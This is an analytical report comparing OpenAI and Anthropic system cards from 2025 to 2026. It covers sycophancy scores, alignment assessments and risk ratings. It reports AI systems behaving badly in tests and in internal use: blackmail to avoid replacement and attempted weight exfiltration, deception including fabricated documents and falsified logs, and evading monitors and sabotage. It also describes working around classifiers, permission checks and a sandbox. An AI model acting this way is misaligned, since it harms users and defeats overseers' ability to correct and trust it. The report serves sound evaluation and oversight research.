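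Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy but is narrower. A model could praise a terrible business plan and still pass the emotional reliance test, because the praise doesn't encourage dependence. OpenAI's separate mental health test, which covers responses to users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, can also miss everyday flattery.

OpenAI first reported emotional reliance scores in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27. Each score is the share of test conversations in which the model's reply did not break OpenAI's policy. ChatGPT's default model from August 15 scored 0.507, and an updated version from October 3 scored 0.976. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update. The gap is large partly because OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warned that the error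 rates do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI had no such test when the August model launched, so it learned only afterward that the model failed about half of these cases.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported a score of 0.688 for the same August model. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, and a shift this large means scores from different documents cannot be compared. The table below therefore compares each new model with an earlier one from the same document.

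| Published | New model | Score | Earlier model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 default, October 3 | 0.976 | GPT-5 default, August 15 | 0.507 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.945 | GPT-5 default, October 3 | 0.986 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.785 | GPT-5 Thinking | 0.812 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.981 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.963 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.995 |
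| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | 0.961 | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 0.989 |

In every row after the first, the new model scored slightly worse than the one before it. Models released in between had improved, so the decline was not steady. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports scores rising from 0.857 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.953 for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.985 for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

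OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 on very long conversations seeded with bad replies from earlier models, which it considered close to a worst case. GPT-5.1 Instant failed 5.5% of these tests, about four times its predecessor's rate. Early data from real users also suggested that it did worse, though with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the tests but better with real users, and the real-user result had high statistical confidence. OpenAI released both models and committed to investigating further.

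By 2026 OpenAI was using simulated users who react to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. The score also changed to the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the score's drop from 0.995 to 0.963 was not statistically significant. A gap of that size would normally be significant with a few hundred independent messages per model. Either the test was small or the failures were concentrated in a few conversations, but the card does not give the number of messages.

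Per-message scores can also understate how often users would encounter a problem. If 3.7% of messages break the policy and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 53% chance of containing at least one violation. At the earlier model's rate of 0.5%, the chance is about 10%. Real failures probably cluster, which would lower both figures. These simulated users are also deliberately difficult.

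OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the ChatGPT models released that August, introduced separate tests for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 on emotional reliance in these tests and its predecessor scored 0.937, a difference that OpenAI did not find significant. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance, both with simulated users and in the tests for teenagers.

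### Which promises outsiders can check

Outsiders can partly verify OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy. The GPT-5 card shows that OpenAI had built a test by August 2025 and used it on a major release, but not that the company runs the test before every launch. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had added mental health and emotional reliance to its pre-deployment safety review. It may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. Researchers can test a released model for sycophancy themselves, but their results would not show what OpenAI checked before release.

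Outsiders can also partly check the promise to explain small updates. The August 2026 card has scores for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant and links to an entry in ChatGPT's release notes dated June 24. That is more than users received in April 2025. But the scores came late. The October 2025 addendum appeared 24 days after the update it covered, and the June 2026 update was already being replaced when the August card published its scores. Anyone can check whether the release notes explain an update's limitations, but an update that OpenAI never announced would be much harder to find.

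OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behavior is the hardest to verify, because the public normally doesn't learn when a model fails an internal review. Launches that go ahead also reveal little. GPT-5.6 Sol's August version scored 0.901 on the self-harm test with simulated users, down from 0.967, a drop OpenAI acknowledged was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model after experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. Those experiments were better evidence than the user approval OpenAI relied on in April 2025, because they measured the harmful behavior directly. But OpenAI had published no score that would stop a launch, so it could release a model with almost any score and still keep this promise.

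The evidence that test results can block a model's deployment is stronger for other kinds of behavior. In 2026 OpenAI introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before wide internal use as coding agents, and it later withheld a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests. Both decisions concerned agents that might exceed their authority, so they don't show that a sycophantic chatbot would fail a launch review.

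Only someone with access to OpenAI's records could check whether the company now gives more weight to testers' doubts. Georgetown Law similarly noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The GPT-5 card added scores the following week but omitted the test messages and scoring rules outsiders would need to repeat the test.

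### A product failure or a gap in safety review

Willison called the episode "an AI personality bug" and compared the post-mortem to the reports engineers write after an outage. Much of the story fits that description. A training change had an unintended side effect, and OpenAI noticed within days and restored the old version. OpenAI's first statement also described a problem with ChatGPT's default personality, and its remedies included giving users more control over that personality. On this view, OpenAI needed better product testing, and grouping the episode with bioweapons or loss of control would exaggerate its seriousness.

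OpenAI's own account provides the best argument that the sycophancy was a safety failure. The company acknowledged that it raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior, and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them received a seriously harmful reply, that would be 50,000 people. The model was sycophantic without anyone attacking or tricking it, so tests aimed at malicious users would have missed the problem however well OpenAI ran them.

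Some of the other evidence is weaker. Georgetown Law cites departures from OpenAI's safety teams, reports of reduced safety testing, and the removal of "mass manipulation" from OpenAI's pre-deployment risk framework ten days before the update. The timing is suggestive, but the missing test and the overruled testers explain the launch more directly. The brief also describes users who became delusional, including a man who died after charging at police with a knife. These cases are a reason to take sycophancy seriously, but the brief does not link them to the April version, which was live for only a few days.

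The cause was probably a mistake in balancing reward signals, as the personality-bug view holds, but that doesn't explain why the review failed to stop the update. OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing behavior had been "less robust and formalized" than the one for the safety risks it tracked. This weakness extended beyond flattery, because the company also used its deception tests mainly to track progress. If the April update had made GPT-4o more likely to lie about its own work, and users had still liked it, the same review could have let it through.

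## Anthropic's alignment assessments from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5.5

The month after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic ChatGPT update, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2025) for the models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It devotes 30 pages to an alignment assessment, which tests and inspects whether a model's behavior matches what its developer intends. OpenAI had tested this kind of behavior mostly to track progress. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, called the assessment the first comprehensive one in the industry.

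Anthropic described the assessment as a pilot and ran most of it only on Opus 4, the more capable of the two models. It tested the finished model and snapshots saved earlier in training.

### What Anthropic looked for in Opus 4

The assessment covered these behaviors, among others:

- Deception and hidden goals. Anthropic found no significant sign of systematic deception. A classifier that read the model's reasoning during training flagged deception in 0.15% of outputs, compared with 0.37% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7.
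- Self-preservation, including blackmail and attempts by the model to copy its own weights to an outside server.
- Sandbagging. Anthropic read transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and found almost nothing. The exception was a test about making influenza virus, where a version without safety training planned to hold back detail in around 2% of transcripts because the information was harmful.
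- Evaluation awareness. Opus 4 made remarks suggesting that it recognized a test in 5 of 414 conversations.
- Obedience to harmful instructions. An early snapshot, told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. Anthropic discovered that it had left a relevant dataset out of training by mistake, and it largely fixed the problem.
- Drastic action that nobody requested. In one simulation the model found that a drug company planned to hide deaths in a clinical trial, and it emailed US regulators and a news outlet before the user could intervene.
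- Sycophancy. Opus 4 was about as sycophantic as earlier Claude models.
- The honesty of its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. This text often left out information that had influenced the answer.
- The ability to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. This is a capability, which Anthropic tested as an extra assurance.

Several of these results come from what Anthropic calls an automated behavioral audit. One AI model plays the human user and tries to get the model under test, the target, to behave badly. It can write the target's system prompt, invent tools and their outputs, insert text into the target's replies, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Anthropic wrote 207 starting instructions, such as giving the target a chance to evade its safeguards, and collected 414 conversations per target, most of them 32 turns long. Claude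 Sonnet 3.7 then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on ten dimensions, including deception and self-preservation.

Anthropic warned that the absolute scores depend on its largely arbitrary choice of instructions. For example, a model can report wrongdoing only if the scenario contains some. The scores are more useful for comparing models, though small differences mean little. A classifier found surprising, high-impact actions in 58 of the 414 conversations with Opus 4, 45 with Sonnet 3.7 and 36 with Sonnet 4. If the conversations were independent, chance could easily explain the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7, but probably not the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. They are not fully independent, because the 414 conversations share 207 instructions.

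Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 looked much more robustly aligned than Opus 4 on the tests it took, but some of Sonnet 4's better behavior might come from noticing the tests. It made remarks suggesting that it recognized a test in 18 of 414 conversations, more than three times as many as Opus 4. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not yet have the data to tell how far such remarks reflect different behavior in real settings.

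### The blackmail test

The assessment's best-known result comes from the blackmail test that the California committee later cited. Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional company, where emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

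Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but sharing Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

The card does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the 84%. The margin would be about 10 percentage points either way with 50 runs, and about 2 with 1,000. The card also gives no figure for the version with different values, or for earlier Claude models, which blackmailed the engineer in "a noticeable fraction of episodes". It also does not give the share of these runs in which the model remarked that the situation looked fictional.

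Anthropic disclosed that it had deliberately designed the artificial scenario to leave Opus 4 only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% blackmail rate comes from the forced choice, with a prompt that directed the model's attention to its goals.

Anthropic's summary described extreme actions of this kind as "rare and difficult to elicit". That is compatible with the 84% figure, because the summary covers all the tests and the 84% comes from one scenario built to produce blackmail. Still, someone who read only the summary would get a very different impression from someone who read only the test. Neither shows how often Opus 4 would blackmail people in real offices, which depends mostly on how often such a situation would arise.

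Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4 would try to escape. When a scenario led the model to believe it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally carried on. Anthropic rarely saw it start an escape itself, and mostly when it was about to undergo extremely harmful retraining and could send its weights to an outside group that seemed safe. In one example, which Anthropic admitted was "stretching the limits of plausibility", the model found evidence that its creators would replace it with a military model serving the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Anthropic gave no rates for these results. It was not acutely concerned about them because it believed its security would stop a model of Opus 4's capability from escaping.

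### Apollo Research's warning about an early snapshot

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research to look for sabotage and deception in an early snapshot of Opus 4. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs, the snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even inside the company.

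Anthropic's own tests had produced findings similar to Apollo's. Anthropic attributed them largely, though not entirely, to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, since most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". It also noted signs that the tests were artificial, such as a company named "SocialMedia Co.", which make the absolute rates hard to interpret. But it called the increase over Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning and changed the model's training to reduce its obedience to harmful system prompts.

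Here, evidence about propensities affected a model before release, although no written threshold required it. The follow-up was the weak point. Apollo's tests produced the most alarming outside result in the card, but Anthropic had no matching outside result for the finished Opus 4 that customers received. It inferred from its own, similar scenarios that the final model behaved roughly like other models already on the market.

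### The biological and cyber results in the same card

The Opus 4 card gives more space to alignment than to biological or cyber risk. The Future of Life Institute counted 16 pages on biological and chemical tests and 7 on cyber tests, and rated the level of detail as high for both, as well as for alignment.

The capability results, however, are easier to interpret. For cyber risk, the Future of Life Institute lists 58 hacking challenges in five categories, 39 more from the public benchmark Cybench, and three simulated networks. A reader knows how many tasks the model faced, and solving one has a fairly clear meaning. For biology, the Institute counted more than ten evaluations, with scores for people and other AI models for comparison. The alignment results are reported less consistently. The audit has 414 conversations per model and margins of error, the blackmail test has a percentage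 without a count, and the escape attempts are described only with phrases such as "generally" and "in a few instances".

Biology tests also had a formal role in the decision to release Opus 4. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the policy's capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. The policy had no such threshold for alignment or, according to the Future of Life Institute, for cyber, even though cyber tests also measure capabilities.

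Anthropic concluded that the behavior it had found in Opus 4 was not a major new risk. It gave three reasons: the model lacked coherent misaligned tendencies, it generally preferred to behave safely, and it was bad at pursuing harmful aims on its own, which is a matter of capability. In the main test of covert sabotage, Anthropic told each model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without looking suspicious to a monitor that could read its reasoning. Opus 4 succeeded in 0% of attempts and Sonnet 3.7 in 12%. When the monitor could not see the reasoning, the rates were 19% for Opus 4 and 25% for Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 kept discussing the harmful task in its reasoning, even after Anthropic told it not to.

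### What later cards added

Anthropic began to run the audit regularly. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025), published that August for Claude Opus 4.1, includes a new round of the audit and a section on "agentic misalignment". Anthropic also ran alignment tests on OpenAI's models. The assessments broadened with the Claude 4.5 models. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists evaluation awareness and sabotage capability among the main subjects of what Anthropic called a comprehensive alignment assessment.

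*AI Transparency Atlas* found studies of the model's internal workings in the Claude 4.5 documentation. Anthropic's earlier assessment of Opus 4 had left out most of the company's interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what the numbers inside a model represent. Tests of behavior and readings of the chain of thought depend on what the model writes. If a model recognizes a test and doesn't mention it, counting its remarks about being tested will miss this, but inspecting its internals might catch it.

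By September 2026 the alignment assessment had grown considerably, to 49 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which contains this assessment, describes a single model released with two levels of safeguards. The whole card has grown too, so alignment still takes up a little under a quarter of it, as it did in 2025.

| | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
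|---|---|---|
| Length of alignment assessment | 30 pages | 49 pages |
| Simulated conversations | Automated audit | Automated audit, with a section on its blind spots |
| Evidence from real use | Reports from staff who tried the model | Monitoring of the model's work inside Anthropic |
| Inspection of model internals | Little | A section on how far the assessment can be trusted |
| Ability to evade safeguards | One main set of sabotage tasks | Four kinds of test |
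| Overall rating of misalignment risk | "Comparable to our prior models" in propensity | "Low" |

One of the four tests of evasion measures whether the model can deliberately take an action very rarely. A model that could deliberately misbehave in only one session in 100,000 would almost certainly pass a test of 300 runs, or one with several hundred more.

Monitoring of internal use avoids some of the problems of staged scenarios because the model is doing real work. Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it launched other AI agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (the model's individual responses), or fewer than 100 per million. In all of them, the model was trying to finish the user's task.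 Anthropic found no sandbagging or long-term strategic deception. However, monitoring detects only recognizable problems, and this limitation matters more as models get better at hiding things.

Mythos 5.1 is better at acting covertly than Opus 4 was. Anthropic ranked it among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In 2025, Anthropic had cited Opus 4's failure at such tasks as a reason not to worry about that model's occasional misbehavior. That reason is weaker for Mythos 5.1, so the case for its safety has to rest more on tests of how it tends to behave and on safeguards outside the model.

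The propensity results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed. On the audit, it did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, from July, and better than its June predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify. It was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, but less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim to have finished a task. During external testing, it also exploited a flaw in the sandbox meant to contain it and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

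### Separate risk reports

A system card describes the tests for one release. In October 2025 Anthropic also began to publish risk reports, which combine test results with other evidence to argue for an overall level of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A separate team within Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, each reviewed the report. The report examined Opus 4, which had already been on sale for months, and Anthropic (2025) noted that its safety framework did not yet depend on the conclusion.

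Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 reached almost the same conclusion. Its argument relied on experience with earlier models, the alignment assessment, and a claim that Opus 4.6 was unable to undermine that assessment. The last claim matters because the test results would be worthless if the model could recognize and defeat the tests. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* uses much the same structure.

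Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at that level of capability, but it admitted to "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

Anthropic later revised one sentence of that report to make a more cautious and much narrower claim. In the first version, Anthropic said it believed it had "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. In the revised version, it claims only a path to significant improvement on the kinds of misalignment already identified in Mythos Preview.

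By May 2026, Anthropic was assessing high-stakes misalignment under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists this risk alongside chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. For Opus 4, the alignment assessment had been separate from the tests that the policy required. Later cards also assess risk under a second framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with laws such as SB 53.

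Anthropic does not write a full risk report for every model. It can instead compare a new release with a more capable model that it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that Claude Fable 5 was more capable overall and posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. For bioweapons, the capability comparison is the most important part of this argument, because a less capable model should generally give an attacker less help. But a less capable model may be more inclined to misbehave, so the argument about misalignment also depends on the new model's alignment tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was less capable than Anthropic's best but had higher alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, though Anthropic still labeled the risk "very low".

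### Why Anthropic rated Opus 5.5's risk as "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. On July 30, it had disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other models broke into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also attributed the new rating to cybersecurity incidents, and reported that Anthropic had an apparently more powerful internal model it did not plan to release.

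The rating changed because the models attacked targets outside the exercise during capability tests. Mythos 5 had already been through an alignment assessment by then, and Anthropic had rated it "very low". The assessment may have caught some signs of the problem, but its results had not led Anthropic to expect this much uncertainty.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the rating remains "low", and for the reasons Anthropic refers readers to the August risk report. That report mainly concerns Mythos 5 and the unreleased model. Its argument has eight parts:

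1. Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the skills to do serious harm unnoticed.
2. The misbehavior Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that is present across most situations, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations has a low expected harm.
5. Monitoring, sandboxes and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment.
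6. The same safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one even if a model has hidden, pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. There is little risk that someone has deliberately trained a model to be misaligned.

The alignment assessment appears by name in the third part, as one of four supporting arguments. The others are experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed bad training processes, and a review of how it trained these models. Anthropic rates each argument separately. Two support the conclusion that hidden pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely", while the overall claim is that it is "very unlikely". Combining weaker arguments into a stronger claim is reasonable if they could fail independently, but less convincing if one thing, such as a model's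 skill at concealment, could defeat several of them together.

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated audit, which now covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it had been given. The company also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests, but acknowledged that the testing still has limits.

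The rating did not return to "very low" even after the best audit result to date. That makes sense if the rating rose because of doubts about the tests and safeguards, since a better score on a test cannot remove doubt about whether the test works. The unchanged rating also means readers cannot tell what audit score, if any, would change it. Anthropic has not published rates for "low" or "very low", and it had already used "very low" for a range of models that it considered increasingly risky.

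METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before release, using five tasks over ten business days, to see how much the model might speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR stated that it did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's announcement names a second outside tester, Frontier Design, without describing what it tested.

### How much a good assessment proves

An author at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, argues that current alignment assessments are weak evidence. Their strength depends mainly on how often a seriously misaligned model would pass. Suppose there is a 5% chance before testing that a model is seriously misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If it would pass 70% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 3.6%. These figures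 are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. Its August risk report lists these limitations: models' covert capabilities may be stronger and evaluation awareness more common than Anthropic believes, and some harmful misalignment may be harder to find than it expects. Each would raise the chance that a misaligned model passes the assessment. Anthropic answers that its overall rating doesn't depend on the assessment alone, because its argument also includes safeguards that would apply if the assessment were wrong. That is a fair defense of the rating, but it is of little help to a reader who wants to know whether the model is aligned.

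For Opus 4, one Claude model played the user and another scored the transcripts. Models trained by the same company in similar ways may share blind spots, so the scoring model could miss kinds of manipulation that it would produce itself. To reduce this problem, Anthropic tried several models as the user, but it took all its published metrics from one of them. It also had people read transcripts for at least 20 hours. Anthropic trained Opus 4 on a small number of prompts derived from the audit, which could make the model look better on the audit than elsewhere. It considered that effect insignificant and added new instructions as a precaution.

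Other critics have focused on process. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model but warned that the way it made such decisions was breaking down. One complaint was that Anthropic's checks for sandbagging relied on the model's visible reasoning. This complaint has since become more serious because Mythos 5.1 can control its visible reasoning so well, although Anthropic now also inspects model internals when judging how reliable its assessment is.

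METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a different part of the February report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for that risk. METR had access to unpublished Anthropic material. Its criticism does not apply directly to misalignment, but it is evidence that a risk report can state a rating with more confidence than its argument supports.

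The August report was better received. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who had been skeptical of such reports, changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to publish. He approved only on the condition that Anthropic had not left out the worst information without saying so, which outsiders cannot check.

### The CAISS critique of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

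The most pointed criticism of how Anthropic presents its results comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. CAISS found that the card disclosed several ways in which the model had become less safe, but without emphasis, under a reassuring headline. It considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model more favorably than the evidence supported.

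Its main example is a result from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to Simula, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test its behavior. Simula also lists worse protection against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and worse handling of conversations about self-harm.

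Simula's account gives the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates or the number of runs. The rate could have risen from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%, and these would call for very different responses. The number of runs affects how strong the evidence is. If two models each had 300 runs, one might misbehave once and the other seven times. If both had the same true rate, the chance of the second model getting at least seven of the eight cases would be 9/256, about 3.5%. That would be suggestive but far from conclusive, whereas 10 cases against 70 would leave little doubt. A sevenfold rise in sabotaging safety research is worrying at any starting rate, because developers increasingly use models to do that research, but it does not by itself show how likely the behavior is.

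Later events give some support to CAISS's complaint about the headline. Anthropic rated Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low" in June, then raised its general rating to "low" two months later, with Mythos 5 among the main models it examined. But it raised the rating because of the cybersecurity incidents, not the results CAISS listed.

Simula also criticizes a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without telling users. Anthropic had revised the card two days after publication. The card's changelog refers to an earlier description of the "initial version" of Anthropic's safeguards on frontier language model development, which may be the safeguard CAISS meant. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the CAISS analysis as a whole.

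CAISS also found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and it credited Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test questions that had leaked into training data. Anthropic's later cards also give bad news more prominence. The summary of the Mythos 5.1 card includes the slight decline on the audit, the weaker honesty under pressure and the sandbox incident. The summary for Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The launch announcement for Opus 5.5, which many more people will read, opens its safety section with the record audit score.

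## OpenAI's reporting of deception from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also tests its models for deception and publishes results, but under its safety framework, those results affect release decisions less than dangerous capabilities do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, almost four months before GPT-5, covers only severe harm. OpenAI defines this as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a much higher threshold than the one in SB 53.

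### How the Preparedness Framework sorted risks

OpenAI divides dangerous capabilities into "tracked" and "research" categories. It measures the tracked ones for every release that the framework covers, and each has two thresholds, High and Critical. For the research categories, which have no thresholds, OpenAI committed to study the threat, develop better tests and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible".

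| Category | Status | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Tracked | High: security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | As above, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use at High |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | High: security controls. Critical: halt development, as above |
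| Long-range autonomy | Research | Write a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Research | Test in a way that overcomes it, or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication | Research | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | Research | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked category, show that the safeguards still hold |
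| Nuclear and radiological | Research | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability, is hard to measure because it makes the test results unreliable. OpenAI also put capabilities in the research category if they cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk.

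OpenAI defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards as an "ability and propensity", and the other six categories as abilities only. In practice, a bad propensity matters mainly when the model also has a tracked capability. A model that often disables its monitor but scores below High in all three tracked categories has crossed no threshold, and the listed response to undermining safeguards does not apply. If the same model had High cyber capability, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards work despite this behavior. Falsely telling a user that it has run some tests probably counts as neither sandbagging nor undermining safeguards, unless the lie distorts an evaluation or weakens a safeguard.

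This makes some sense, because a disposition can do limited damage without the matching ability, but it depends on someone noticing the disposition. The LessWrong commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the research categories but raised the concern that it might be hard to notice a model undermining safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The EU Code, by contrast, treats large-scale manipulation as one of its four specified risks.

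### How the wording of a prompt changed GPT-5's honesty

The GPT-5 card included deception tests that Apollo Research ran before the release. Apollo's later post, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, describes them in more detail and corrects part of the original analysis. Across 24 simulated environments, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 2.46% of runs on average. The rate was 5.12% for o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, and 28.36% for a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

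In one environment, the model takes measurements for an organization and reports them to an auditor. The model has a reason to lie, because regulators may shut the organization down if they see the true values. Apollo recorded whether the model reported a false value and whether it stuck to that value during the audit. Apollo ran the test with two versions of the goal in the system prompt, roughly "Your goal is X" and the stronger "Your only goal is X; nothing else matters".

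| Model | False value, plain goal | False value, strong goal |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 3% | 21% |
| GPT-5 helpful-only | 93% | 99% |

More precisely, GPT-5's rate was 3.4% with the plain goal and about six times higher, at 21%, with the strong goal, which added only a few words. GPT-5 typically reasoned that the strong goal overrode its default policy of honesty, while under the plain goal it tended to invent excuses. For example, when asked for a refrigerator's temperature, it made up a backup refrigerator and a temperature for it.

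GPT-5's actual rate of falsifying logs would depend on how often customers put the model in this position and what they write in the prompt, so neither figure measures it. The model would lie in about 5% of such situations if one customer in ten used the stronger wording, and in about 12% if half did. A system card that gave only one of the two figures could mislead readers even though it was accurate.

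The results also depend on the choice of environment. GPT-5 was about half as deceptive as o3 on average, but clearly less honest than o3 in the log test. Apollo Research found that the definition of deception could change a result even more than the prompt. In a test built on impossible coding tasks, a stricter definition cut the rate from 57% to 2.1%. If all 24 environments count equally, that change lowers the average by about 2.3 percentage points, nearly halving it to 2.46%. Apollo disclosed the change, and GPT-5's rate was still about half of o3's, so the comparison between the models looks more reliable than either model's rate.

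GPT-5 also reasoned in 48% of samples about how someone would grade the task and which behavior would earn a reward. In 14%, it recognized a test of alignment specifically. The GPT-5 card had reported that the model was less likely to deceive when it recognized a test, which suggested that it behaved well because it was being tested.

Apollo later withdrew that interpretation. It found that the apparent link between recognizing a test and being honest came largely from pooling different environments. The pooled correlation between recognition and deception was only −0.051, and it disappeared within most environments. Pooling can create such a link when the more obvious tests also give the model less reason to lie, even if recognition changes nothing within any environment. In one environment, the model was more deceptive in the samples where it recognized an alignment test, because it thought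 harder about the ethical conflict before breaking the rule. Apollo still could not rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

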